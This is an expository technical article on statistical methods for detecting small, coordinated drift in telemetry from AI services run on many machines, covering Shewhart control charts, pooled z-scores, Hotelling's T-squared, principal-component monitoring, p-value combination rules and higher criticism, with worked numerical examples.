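# Combining weak signals to detect coherent drift in distributed AI systems

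## Telemetry, drift and control charts

Operators of large computer systems judge their condition mostly from telemetry, the measurements a system reports about itself as it runs, such as response times, error counts, answer lengths and quality scores. They usually plot each measurement, set upper and lower limits, and investigate whatever crosses a limit. This works well when a fault moves one measurement a long way, but it tends to miss faults that cause small shifts across many measurements. AI services that run on many machines are prone to such faults because the machines often share the same model, instructions and software release.

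Suppose a chatbot service runs on 1,000 machines. Every five minutes, a grading program on each machine scores 100 answers from 1 to 5 and reports the average. In a normal week that average is around 4.20 and typically varies by about 0.10. A machine's dashboard turns red if the average falls below 3.90 or rises above 4.50. An engineer then ships a configuration change that makes answers slightly worse on every machine, and the averages drop to around 4.17. No dashboard turns red, and an engineer who opens any one chart sees nothing unusual, because readings of 4.17 were common before the change. But a drop of 0.03 is equivalent to three in every 100 answers losing a full point, or 3,000 of the 100,000 answers graded across the service every five minutes.

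### What an AI system emits

Some telemetry measures how a system runs. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for telemetry, so that tools from different makers can read it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* cover the duration of a request, the wait for the first token (a word or piece of a word), the time per token after that, the number of tokens used and the class of any error. The conventions have software record durations in a histogram whose bucket boundaries double each time (2.56 seconds, 5.12, 10.24 and so on). If responses slow from 6 seconds to 7, they stay in the same bucket, so it is useful to keep the average as well as the bucket counts when looking for small changes.

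Other measurements describe what the model produces. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the tokens a model uses for reasoning, the reason it stopped generating, and the score, label and explanation an evaluator gave an answer.

Agents also record what they do. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and using the results to choose its next step. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that work together on IT operations and record their own model calls and tool calls as traces, which show a request's path through the system. Each agent writes a separate log, so following one request means joining the logs of all the agents that handled it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, also lists memory reads and writes, the branches an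 agent took, and totals such as step counts and error rates. These records are less regular than those of older software. *Agent System Operations* (2026) explains that fixed interfaces largely determine what the parts of a conventional service send to one another, whereas agents generate the inputs and outputs of each step as they go. The number of tool calls per request can therefore change because users have started asking different questions, even when the system has no fault.

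*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that commercial monitoring platforms increasingly capture usage per person and end-user feedback, in addition to the traces, costs, latencies and graded quality they already record. Usage and feedback data are hard to interpret on their own. For example, if the intended users abandon an agent that passes every benchmark, the platform records the fall in usage but not the kind of failure that caused it.

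Ten measurements from each of 1,000 machines produce 10,000 series to watch, and the definitions of those measurements are still changing. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* had the status "Development", and they specified that existing software should keep emitting the version it already emitted by default. Upgrading the measuring software can therefore rename a measurement or change what it counts, so a plot may jump even though the service's behavior hasn't changed.

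### Streams, baselines and drift

A stream is one measurement tracked over time for one machine, agent or component, such as the graded quality on machine 417. Its baseline is the record of normal behaviour that operators compare new values with.

A dashboard that uses the previous seven days as its baseline adjusts to growth in traffic, but it also adjusts to a gradual decline in quality. Suppose quality falls by 0.003 points a day. Those seven days are on average four days earlier, so each day's reading is 0.012 points below their mean, however long the decline continues. After 100 days, quality has fallen by 0.30 points, but the dashboard still shows a gap of only 0.012. A fixed baseline would show the full decline, but it becomes outdated whenever the operator makes a legitimate change to the model.

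Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of a stream, as opposed to a passing fluctuation. Work on machine learning uses the word somewhat more narrowly, for changes in what goes into and comes out of a model. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, write $X$ for the inputs, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's predictions and $Y$ for the true answers, and separate

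- feature drift, $P(X_{old}) \neq P(X_{new})$: the inputs have changed;
- prediction drift, $P(\hat{Y}_{old}) \neq P(\hat{Y}_{new})$: the outputs have changed;
- concept drift, $P(Y \mid X_{old}) \neq P(Y \mid X_{new})$: the right answer to a given input has changed.

Feature drift and prediction drift may be harmless. Concept drift usually makes the model perform worse, and it is hard to detect because in many real systems the true answers arrive late or only in part. The same drift alarm can have different causes that call for different responses. In an example from the survey, page visits from younger users suddenly drop in the data for a model that predicts which customers will leave. The right response is to wait if a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, to retrain the model if a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, and to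 repair the pipeline if a silent change of data format has corrupted the input.

Coherent drift is drift in many streams that has a common cause or direction, where each change is too small to stand out alone. The 1,000 quality scores that slip from 4.20 to 4.17 are an example. The streams do not all have to move the same way or measure the same thing. One fault might shorten answers, raise the number of tool calls and make users rephrase their questions a little more often.

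To see such a change, operators compute a composite indicator, a single number derived from many streams, to judge the state of the whole system. The simplest is an average over all machines. Leest and colleagues report from practice that failures often affect only a small part of the inputs and do not show up in a global figure. For example, a fault that ruins the answers on five machines out of 1,000 barely changes the average.

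Structural aggregation combines streams using the relations among them as well as how far each has moved. Long answers take longer to generate, so latency and output length normally rise together. If latency rises slightly while length falls slightly, the combination may be very unusual even though each reading is ordinary. Other relations come from the layout of the system, such as which machines share a software version or which agent calls which. Forty slightly slow machines scattered across a fleet mean little on their own, but the pattern is worth investigating if those forty are the only ones running last night's release.

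"Structural signal aggregation" is a descriptive phrase for this, and searches of the web and research preprints found no established method of that name. The closest match in wording, *Optimal Structure of Signal Networks for Efficient Information Aggregation* (2025), is about aggregating a network's nodes to represent its overall state concisely, with the brain as an important example. It is not about drift. The closest match in meaning is an algorithm sketched in *Under the hood*, from the vendor Neraium. The algorithm measures how far current readings lie from their average, taking into account how the variables usually move together, and compares that distance with a threshold. A reading over the threshold counts only if it persists, related measurements agree with it and it is physically plausible. *Under the hood* is a product description without test results, so it shows how one company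 uses the idea but is not evidence that the method works.

### Shewhart's chart

All of these methods depend on measuring how unusual a single reading is. The standard deviation, written $\sigma$, measures how far readings typically lie from their mean $\mu$ (the square root of the average squared distance). In the chatbot case, $\mu = 4.20$ and $\sigma = 0.10$ for a machine's five-minute average. Scores for single answers vary far more. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.0, an average of 100 of them has a standard deviation of $1.0/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$.

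A z-score, $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, gives a reading's distance from the mean in standard deviations. A reading of 4.17 has $z = -0.3$ and a reading of 3.90 has $z = -3$. Since z-scores have no units, an engineer can use them to compare a latency in seconds with a quality score. The p-value is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a reading at least as far from the mean as the one observed. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), it is 0.76 at $z = -0.3$ and 0.0027 at $z = -3$. The p-value is often misread as the probability that nothing has changed, which also depends on how often the system breaks.

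Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Labs, introduced the control chart in a memo of about one page in May 1924. Bell had buried amplifiers and other equipment underground, where repairs were expensive, and its engineers had noticed that readjusting a manufacturing process in response to every flaw made the product vary more. They needed a rule for when to leave the process alone. Shewhart's chart plots a statistic over time around a centre line, with limits usually three standard deviations above and below it. He attributed variation inside the limits to common causes, the many small influences that always act on the process. A point outside the limits suggests a special cause, which is not part of the normal process and should be investigated.

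For the chatbot, the mix of questions in a given five minutes is a common cause of variation, and the bad configuration is a special cause. Coherent drift is hard to detect because a special cause produces readings that look exactly like common-cause variation on any one chart.

Control limits are set at three standard deviations partly because few readings can fall that far from the mean, even when the distribution is unknown. The proportion is at most 1 in 9 for any distribution with a finite variance, at most 4 in 81 (about 1 in 20) if the distribution has a single peak, and about 1 in 370 if it is normal. Shewhart did not think the theorems sufficient, and held that the real justification for the limits was evidence that they worked. The gap between 1 in 20 and 1 in 370 matters for AI telemetry because token counts and latencies tend to have a long tail of large values, so a chart that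 assumes a normal distribution may give many more false alarms than its designer planned. Averages over many requests are closer to normal, which is a good reason to plot averages.

### Process control and anomaly detection

Statistical process control, which grew out of Shewhart's chart, has two phases. Engineers first study the process, remove special causes and record how it behaves when stable. They then monitor the process against that record. The procedure therefore has a stated baseline. It also has a chosen false-alarm rate, expressed as the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. An operator who considers one false alarm in 370 checks too many can widen the limits and calculate how much this lengthens the detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm.

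Anomaly detection instead looks for unusual data points. Its methods can handle images, text and hundreds of variables at once, and they do not require the process to have ever been stable. However, they often lack a stated baseline or a controlled false-alarm rate. A common design ranks all points by how unusual they look and flags a fixed share, such as the top 1 per cent. If someone refits such a detector on each day's data, it flags 1 per cent of the chatbot's answers both before and after the bad configuration, so the number of flags does not reveal the change.

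The unit of judgement also differs. Leest and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution detection, which flags individual inputs far from anything in the training data, from drift detection, which looks for a change in a batch. In the chatbot case, no single answer is odd, but mediocre answers have become somewhat more common, so a method that inspects answers one at a time cannot detect the change.

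Anomaly detection and process control overlap. An engineer can calibrate an anomaly detector on a fixed period of normal data, set its threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate and plot its daily score on a control chart. Process control is vulnerable here because it assumes a stable process, such as a factory filling line that does the same thing all day. An AI service, by contrast, gets new models, prompts and users, and its traffic varies with the time of day. Readings five minutes apart resemble each other, so the standard limits, which assume independent readings, can give too many false alarms. The usual remedy is to model the daily pattern and chart the residuals.

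Neither discipline is practised everywhere. Leest and colleagues describe engineers who write alert rules from their own judgement, such as one that triggers when the fraction of premium accounts changes by more than ten per cent, and who often document them only in chat messages or personal notes. Poorly calibrated thresholds lead to alert fatigue, in which staff stop taking alarms seriously. Across three workshops in 2025 and a literature review, the US standards body NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

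### One chart, and a thousand

For a normal distribution, the chance that a reading falls outside limits at three standard deviations is 0.0027 when nothing has changed, so the average run length is $1/0.0027 \approx 370$ checks. After a lasting shift of $\delta$ standard deviations the chance becomes

$$P(Z > 3 - \delta) + P(Z < -3 - \delta),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and the average wait is again one divided by that chance. The table gives the results for independent readings, with the waiting time for one check every five minutes.

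| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm at one check | Average wait, in checks | Average wait, in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (false alarms only) | 0.27% | 370 | 31 hours |
| 0.3 | 0.40% | 253 | 21 hours |
| 1 | 2.3% | 44 | 3.7 hours |
| 2 | 16% | 6.3 | 32 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 10 minutes |

Shewhart's chart works very well for the large shifts at the bottom of this table but is nearly useless for the small ones at the top. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations, the size in the chatbot case, shortens the average wait for an alarm only from about 370 checks to about 250. An engineer learns almost nothing from an alarm after 250 checks, because a healthy machine often produces one by then too.

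With 1,000 streams, each round of checks yields $1{,}000 \times 0.0027 = 2.7$ false alarms on average, or nearly 780 a day at one round every five minutes. If the streams are independent, 93 per cent of rounds contain at least one false alarm. Real streams are correlated, which leaves the average at 2.7 but makes the alarms cluster. If all 1,000 streams drift by 0.3 standard deviations, the average rises from 2.7 to about 4 alarms per round. The person on call would have trouble noticing this, because over a quarter of rounds have four or more alarms even when nothing is wrong.

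Wider limits reduce false alarms but slow detection. To bring the whole fleet back to one false alarm in 370 rounds, the limits have to be about 4.7 standard deviations. Any given machine then takes around 170,000 checks on average, more than a year and a half, to cross its limit after the 0.3 shift. Some machine among the 1,000 would cross its limit sooner, after about 170 rounds on average, but that is only about twice as often as false alarms occur.

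Another old remedy is to look for patterns inside the limits, such as seven readings in a row on the same side of the centre line. Chance alone produces such a run about once in 127 checks, and after a shift of 0.3 standard deviations the average wait is about 70. The run rule therefore distinguishes a shift from chance a bit better than the three-sigma rule does, but it gives three times as many false alarms. Writers on quality control have argued for runs of six, seven, eight and nine, and their main point of agreement is that the length has to be chosen before anyone looks at the data. The run rule improves on the plain chart because it uses several readings instead of one. CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small departures, takes this much further.

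### Detection and warning

In the chatbot case, even a perfect detector would have signalled only after users had begun to receive worse answers. With an average wait of 253 rounds, about 760,000 graded answers would have lost a point before a given machine's chart signalled. Such an alarm, however quick, is early detection, because the change has already begun. Early warning means signalling harm before it occurs, which requires a data stream that changes first. If a failing database forces the agents to retry their calls for some hours before their answers get worse, a chart of retries can give early warning that a chart of answer quality cannot.

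Early detection and early warning call for different evidence. For early detection, an operator has to show that the stream has changed, and the average run length describes how often false alarms will occur. For early warning, the operator must also show that changes of this sort tend to come before harm, which a control chart cannot establish. In the survey by Leest and colleagues, practitioners report that many shifts turn out to be harmless and that some failures come with no detectable shift. To learn how often a rise in retries precedes a failure, the operator needs a record of past failures and of the times when retries rose but no failure followed.

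## Combining many signals at one moment

An operator with many machines can combine a single reading from each instead of waiting for a series of readings from one. How much this helps depends mainly on how much ordinary variation the machines share and how many of them the fault affects.

### The gain from pooling

Suppose an operator converts the latest quality score on each of 100 machines to a z-score, adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of their number:

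$$S = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_N}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

If the streams vary independently, their variances add, so the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$ and $S$ has a standard deviation of 1. If every stream moves by $\delta$ standard deviations, the sum moves by $N\delta$ and $S$ moves by $\sqrt{N}\,\delta$.

With 100 streams and a shift of 0.3, $S$ moves by 3, so a chart of $S$ with three-sigma limits raises an alarm at half the checks. The average wait for an alarm falls from 253 checks (21 hours) on one machine's chart to 2 checks (10 minutes), while false alarms stay at one in 370 checks. With 1,000 independent machines, $S$ moves by 9.5, and the first check after the change is almost certain to raise an alarm.

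### Common noise and the effective number of signals

Machines in one service do not vary independently. If users ask harder questions in the evening, scores dip a little everywhere. A simple model of this is

$$z_i = \sqrt{r}\,C + \sqrt{1-r}\,e_i,$$

where $C$ is common noise, $e_i$ is the machine's own noise, and all of these are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Any two streams then have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum is $N + N(N-1)r$ instead of $N$, because every pair of streams now contributes to it. After division by the correct standard deviation, a uniform shift of $\delta$ moves the sum by

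$$\delta\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}}.$$

The fraction under the root is the effective number of signals, the number of independent streams that would carry as much information about a uniform shift. At $r = 0.05$, 100 streams count as about 17, and the standardised sum moves by 1.2 instead of 3. The average wait rises from 2 checks to about 26, or a little over two hours. Adding 900 more machines raises the effective number only to 19.6, and it can never exceed $1/r = 20$, because more machines average out individual noise but do not reduce $C$. In the chatbot case, $r = 0.05$ means the whole fleet's quality varies with a standard deviation of about 0.022 points, so a drop of 0.03 points does not stand out much.

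A correlation of 0.05 is easy to overlook, since a scatter plot of two machines' scores would show no visible pattern. But an operator who assumes independence divides the sum of 100 z-scores by 10, when the sum's standard deviation is 24.4. The "three-sigma" limits then lie only 1.2 standard deviations from the centre, and the chart gives a false alarm at 22 per cent of checks, or about one every 23 minutes.

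The operator can avoid this without estimating thousands of correlations, by converting each stream in the baseline record to z-scores and computing the variance of the average across streams. One divided by that variance is the effective number of signals. This works even when some pairs of machines are more closely related than others, because the formula holds exactly if $r$ is the average correlation over all pairs.

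Unequal weights, such as weighting each machine by its traffic, also lose information. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) gives the effective sample size of a weighted combination as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If 10 of 100 machines carry half the traffic and the other 90 share the rest equally, the effective sample size is 36, even with no correlation between machines. Traffic weights make sense for measuring harm to users, but equal weights are better for detecting a shift of the same size on every machine.

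### Why direction matters

Common noise hides a uniform shift because the two look alike. It does not hide a change that moves some machines up and others down. Suppose a routing bug sends harder questions to half of the 100 machines and easier ones to the other half, so that scores fall by 0.3 standard deviations on the first 50 and rise by 0.3 on the rest. The fleet average does not move. But if the operator subtracts the total for one half from the total for the other, $C$ cancels, and the standardised difference moves by

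$$\frac{0.3\sqrt{100}}{\sqrt{1-0.05}} \approx 3.1,$$

slightly more than the 3 that the plain sum reaches with independent streams. Correlation helps here, because it means that less of each machine's variation is its own.

Operators have a strong reason to release changes in stages, because they can then compare machines that have the change with machines that don't. If a bad configuration goes to 50 of 100 machines first, the difference between the two halves' averages shifts by about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for the fleet average after a full release. With 1,000 machines, the difference shifts by 4.9 and the fleet average by only 1.3. The comparison is useless once every machine has the new configuration, and it never helps with a fault in something both halves share, such as an outside search engine.

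Harold Hotelling's T-squared statistic, from 1931, takes account of direction automatically. For a vector of readings $\mathbf{x}$ with baseline mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of variances and covariances of all the streams), it is

$$T^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

$T^2$ is a squared distance from normal that gives more weight to deviations in directions where the streams usually vary less. For two z-scores with correlation $r$, it is $(z_1^2 - 2rz_1z_2 + z_2^2)/(1-r^2)$. Suppose latency and answer length have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation high, $T^2$ is about 1, which is ordinary. If latency is one standard deviation high and length is one standard deviation low, $T^2$ is 20, and a healthy system would produce a value that large about once in 22,000 checks.

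$T^2$ works well with two streams but poorly with 100. When nothing has changed, its mean over 100 streams is 100 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$. If the streams are independent and all move by 0.3, $T^2$ rises by $100 \times 0.3^2 = 9$ on average, which is less than one standard deviation. With the limit set for one false alarm in 370 checks, $T^2$ takes nearly 60 checks on average to detect this shift, while the plain sum takes 2. The sum is faster because it responds only to streams moving together, whereas $T^2$ is equally sensitive to every other pattern that 100 streams could form and picks up noise from all of them.

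*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) gives a general form of this result. For independent streams, $T^2$ is a sum of squared z-scores, and such a test becomes powerless as the number of streams grows if the sum of the squared shifts is small compared with the square root of that number. In the example, the sum is 9 and the square root is 10. $T^2$ still has the highest guaranteed power of any test against shifts of a given total size in an unknown direction, so it is a reasonable choice for an operator who has no idea what a fault would look like. But operators usually have some idea of what coherent drift would look like, and $T^2$ loses too much power by not using it.

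$T^2$ also needs a good estimate of $\Sigma$. If an operator estimates the mean and covariance of 100 streams from 200 baseline readings, a healthy new reading has an average $T^2$ of about 204 instead of 100, and the textbook limit of 144 would flag more than nine healthy readings in ten. An exact correction based on the F-distribution restores the false-alarm rate but not the lost sensitivity. For the 10,000 series of a 1,000-machine service, $\Sigma$ has about 50 million distinct entries, and its estimate cannot be inverted until the operator has more than 10,000 readings. Collecting that many at one every five minutes takes 35 days, and few AI services go that long without a change to the model or its instructions.

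### Monitoring principal components

Principal-component monitoring avoids inverting a huge matrix. Principal components are uncorrelated weighted sums of the streams, ordered by how much of the baseline variation each carries. An operator keeps the first few, which usually reflect things like the daily cycle of traffic, and computes two statistics from each new reading. The first is $T^2$ on the kept components, $\sum_j t_j^2/\lambda_j$, where $t_j$ is the reading's score on component $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is that score's baseline variance. The second is the squared error, the sum of squares of the part of the reading that the kept components don't reproduce. A large $T^2$ means the system has moved unusually far in a familiar direction, as in a very busy hour, while a large squared error means the usual relations among the streams no longer hold.

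The squared error can reveal a fault even if no average changes. For example, consider latency and answer length again, with a correlation of 0.9. The main component is their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$, with a variance of 1.9, and the remainder is their difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$, with a variance of 0.1. Suppose a caching error makes latency depend on which server holds a file instead of on answer length. Both streams might keep the same mean and spread, so their separate charts would look normal indefinitely. But the variance of the difference rises from 0.1 to 1, and the squared error crosses its limit at about one check in three, up from one in 370.

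Relations can also tighten. If 100 machines start to wait on the same overloaded database, the correlation among them might rise from 0.05 to 0.3. The variance of the main component then rises fivefold, and $T^2$ on that component crosses its limit at nearly one check in five. The squared error falls, so a lower limit on it is useful as well as an upper one.

Principal components don't help with a small uniform shift, though. When common noise affects all machines equally, the main component is the fleet average, and a shift of 0.3 on every machine still moves it by only 1.2 standard deviations. The routing bug, which raises half the machines and lowers the others, shows up only in the squared error. But that statistic covers 99 directions, so the bug adds only about 9 to a quantity with a standard deviation of 13. The components reflect how the system varied in the past, and there is no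 reason to expect the next fault to line up with them.

### Dense and sparse changes

In the examples so far, the fault has affected all or half of the machines. Suppose instead that only one of 100 independent streams shifts, by 5 standard deviations. The sum moves by just $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$ of its own standard deviations, which is hard to detect, but the largest z-score will probably reveal the fault at once. The largest of 100 z-scores needs a higher limit than a single one, but a shift this big will usually still exceed it. A sum is therefore best for a dense change and a maximum for a very sparse one.

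Statisticians usually study this choice in terms of combining p-values, which is convenient because p-values put latencies, error counts and quality scores on the same scale. Three old methods cover most of the ground:

- Stouffer's method converts each p-value back to a z-score, adds the z-scores and divides by $\sqrt{N}$. For normal readings and one-sided p-values this is the sum $S$ again.
- Fisher's method computes $-2\sum \ln p_i$, which for independent streams follows a chi-squared distribution with $2N$ degrees of freedom when nothing has changed.
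- Tippett's method takes the smallest p-value, which amounts to taking the largest z-score.

*Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) traces Stouffer's method to a 1949 footnote in which three z-values are summed and the total is divided by $\sqrt{3}$.

The table shows the approximate chance that each of these methods, and the sum of squared z-scores, raises an alarm at one check of 100 independent normal streams. The shifts are all in the harmful direction, the p-values are one-sided, and every rule has a limit that gives one false alarm in 370 checks. For the plain sum, this means one limit at 2.78 instead of limits at 3 on both sides.

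| Rule | All 100 streams move by 0.3 | Ten streams move by 2 | One stream moves by 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of z-scores (Stouffer) | 59% | 22% | 1% |
| Fisher's method | 48% | 55% | 9% |
| Sum of squared z-scores ($T^2$) | 2% | 40% | 14% |
| Largest z-score (Tippett) | 1% | 19% | 83% |

No rule can be the best against every kind of change. As Heard and Rubin-Delanchy recount, Allan Birnbaum showed in 1954 that any sensible way of combining independent p-values is the best possible against some kind of change. They work out which kind suits each method. Stouffer's is the most powerful when normal readings all shift by the same amount, which is the chatbot case. Fisher's is the most powerful when the readings are exponential waiting times and the waits get longer, so it is a natural candidate for latencies. They find little to recommend in Tippett's method, since it is exactly optimal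 only under very artificial conditions. That seems a bit harsh for monitoring, where a single broken machine is common and using the largest z-score is close to the best an operator could do.

Fisher's method looks like a good compromise in the table because its p-values are one-sided. With two-sided p-values, which treat a rise and a fall alike, it loses most of its advantage over the sum of squares in the first column. An operator who knows that only falling quality matters should build that in before combining the streams. If $k$ of $N$ streams move by $\mu$, the sum moves by $k\mu/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations and the sum of squares by $k\mu^2/\sqrt{2N}$. Roughly, then, using the direction helps more than the extra weight squaring gives to large shifts whenever $\mu$ is less than $\sqrt{2}$, regardless of how many streams have moved. Coherent drift is mostly in that range, since its shifts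 are too small to see on any one chart.

If the direction of the shift is unknown, the better rule depends on how many streams are affected. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the sum of squares is close to optimal when at least about $\sqrt{N}$ of the $N$ streams have moved (100 of 10,000), and that the maximum is optimal when no more than about $N^{1/4}$ have (10 of 10,000). If only one of 10,000 streams has shifted, the shift must be on the order of 10 standard deviations for the sum of squares to detect it, but only about 4.3 for the maximum.

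Operators rarely know in advance whether the next fault will be dense or sparse, so it makes sense to chart both the sum and the maximum. If each gets half of the false-alarm budget, their limits rise only slightly and they miss few extra faults. In the table's first column, the chance of an alarm from the sum falls from 59 to 50 per cent, and in the last column, the chance from the maximum falls from 83 to 79 per cent. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, suggest much the same for methods that follow streams over time. They simulated changes of equal total strength in 1, 25, 50 or all of 100 streams, and found that the methods designed for sparse changes were fastest when one stream changed but lost their lead as the change spread.

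An operator who knows the system's layout can turn a sparse change into a dense one. Suppose the 40 slow machines from the earlier example are the only ones running last night's release, and each is slower by half a standard deviation in a fleet of 1,000. The standardised sum over the whole fleet moves by 0.6, but the standardised sum over those 40 machines moves by 3.2. If the operator watches 20 such groups, the limit for each must rise to about 3.65 to keep the false-alarm rate the same. The chance of an alarm at one check is still about 31 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for the fleet-wide sum. This is the simplest form of structural aggregation, and it requires only a record of which machine runs which release.

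### Higher criticism

Some changes fall between the two extremes, affecting too few streams to shift a sum noticeably and too weak to stand out in any single stream. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) treats these as a separate problem, in which fewer than $\sqrt{K}$ of $K$ p-values carry a weak signal. Higher criticism is the best-known tool for this problem.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the idea to a story in the statistician John Tukey's class notes of 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5 per cent level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin do this at every level of significance at once and take the most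 surprising one. With the p-values in increasing order, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots$, the statistic is

$$HC = \max_{1 \le i \le \alpha_0 N} \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\bigl(i/N - p_{(i)}\bigr)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a cut-off such as one half. Each term is a z-score for the number of p-values at or below $p_{(i)}$.

Three-sigma limits would cause too many false alarms with $HC$. Donoho and Jin show that when nothing has changed, $HC$ has a heavy upper tail, mostly because of the smallest p-value. By their formula, that p-value alone pushes $HC$ over 3 at about 9 per cent of checks. They recommend leaving out p-values below $1/N$. By their approximation for this version, the limit for one false alarm in 370 checks is about 4.8 with 10,000 streams.

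Suppose 30 of 10,000 independent series rise by 3 standard deviations. In an ordinary round, about 2.3 series on average exceed 3.5 standard deviations. After the change about 11.6 do, which is 6 standard deviations above the usual count. Higher criticism then raises an alarm in roughly three rounds out of four. At the same false-alarm rate, the maximum raises an alarm in about half of rounds, the sum of squares in a fifth and the plain sum in 3 per cent.

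Donoho and Jin also describe exactly which changes anyone could hope to detect. Let the number of affected streams be $N^{1-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between ½ and 1, and let each of them move by $\sqrt{2a\ln N}$. As $N$ grows, the detection boundary is

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34, \\ \bigl(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\bigr)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

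If $a$ is below $\rho^*(\beta)$, every test fails, meaning its chances of a false alarm and a miss add up to nearly 1. Above it, higher criticism separates the two cases almost perfectly, without needing to know $a$ or $\beta$. The maximum follows the second formula over the whole range, so it matches higher criticism for very sparse changes but needs a larger shift for less sparse ones. Fisher's method fails throughout this range for shifts up to $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. With 10,000 streams of which about 40 have moved ($\beta = 0.6$), the boundary is about 1.4 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.6 for the maximum.

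For weak signals ($a$ below ¼), Donoho and Jin find that the most informative readings lie near twice the size of the shift. If the affected streams have moved by 1.5, counting readings above 3 works better than counting readings above 1.5. Readings above 3 are rare in all streams, but they are proportionally much more common in the affected streams than in the unaffected ones.

These results describe what happens as $N$ goes to infinity, and an AI service with 10,000 series is far from that limit. Donoho and Jin acknowledge this limitation. In one of their examples, 1,000 of a million tests shift by about 1.2 standard deviations, which is above the boundary and therefore detectable in theory. But the expected excess is 1.6 standard deviations, while higher criticism reaches about 2.3 by chance alone. Even with ten billion tests, the excess is still slightly below the chance level. The boundary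 is therefore a good guide to which signals are undetectable, but much less reliable for predicting which ones can be detected at realistic sizes.

Unlike a sum, higher criticism also provides a list of the streams likely to have caused an alarm. In *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection*, Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024) compute the statistic at each moment from the p-values of many monitored streams. They then list the streams whose p-values are no larger than the one that maximizes the statistic.

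### What dependence does to the guarantees

The limits for Stouffer's and Fisher's methods and the usual limit for higher criticism assume that the streams are independent. If 100 independent streams all have a p-value of 0.05 at the same moment, Stouffer's method gives a z-score of 16, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. If the streams are instead 100 copies of one measurement, the evidence is only as strong as a single p-value of 0.05, which turns up once in 20 checks on a healthy system. With a correlation of 0.05 between streams, the correct z-score is 6.7. The p-values at that moment are the same in all three cases, so the cases can only be distinguished using the baseline record.

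Ignoring correlation raises the false alarm rate of Fisher's method about as much as that of the plain sum. With 100 normal streams at a correlation of 0.05, a limit that should give one false alarm in 370 checks gives roughly one in ten. The same problem can arise when several detectors on one AI model are merged, as *Combine and Conquer* (2024) does with Fisher's and Stouffer's methods to detect shifted data and inputs unlike the training data. Scores from the same input to the same model are unlikely to be independent, so it is safer to set the limit from normal data than from the chi-squared table.

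Bonferroni's method raises an alarm when the smallest of $N$ p-values is below $\alpha/N$. Its false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ however the p-values depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of $N$ events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The method is conservative, and it gives 100 copies of a p-value of 0.05 a combined p-value of 1.

The Cauchy combination test is a newer attempt to protect against correlated p-values while losing less statistical power. It converts each p-value to $\tan\{(0.5-p_i)\pi\}$, averages the results to get $T$, and returns a combined p-value of $\tfrac12 - \arctan(T)/\pi$. For the 100 p-values of 0.05 it returns 0.05, which is correct if they are copies of one another. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) notes that the test has the correct false-alarm rate for both independent and perfectly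 correlated p-values. However, a p-value of 1 becomes minus infinity and overrides all the other evidence, which a truncated version of the test fixes.

The Cauchy test may not be the best choice for correlated telemetry. Gui, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* that, for very low false-alarm rates, it has more power than Bonferroni's method only if the p-values tend to become extreme together and the change is not extremely sparse. Normal streams fail the first condition unless they are perfectly correlated. The chatbot's quality scores are averages and close to normal, so the Cauchy test would keep false alarms down but would do little better than watching the worst machine. It would lose the gain from pooling that makes coherent drift detectable. It might do better on error counts if a single outage sends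 many of them to extreme values together.

Hall and Jin (2010) conclude in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* that independent noise is the hardest case for higher criticism. The standard method ignores dependence among streams and performs much worse when that dependence is strong. Their version first transforms the readings to make the noise independent (whitening), which makes isolated signals stand out more. In their example, where neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.4, whitening raises isolated signals from 1 to about 1.2.

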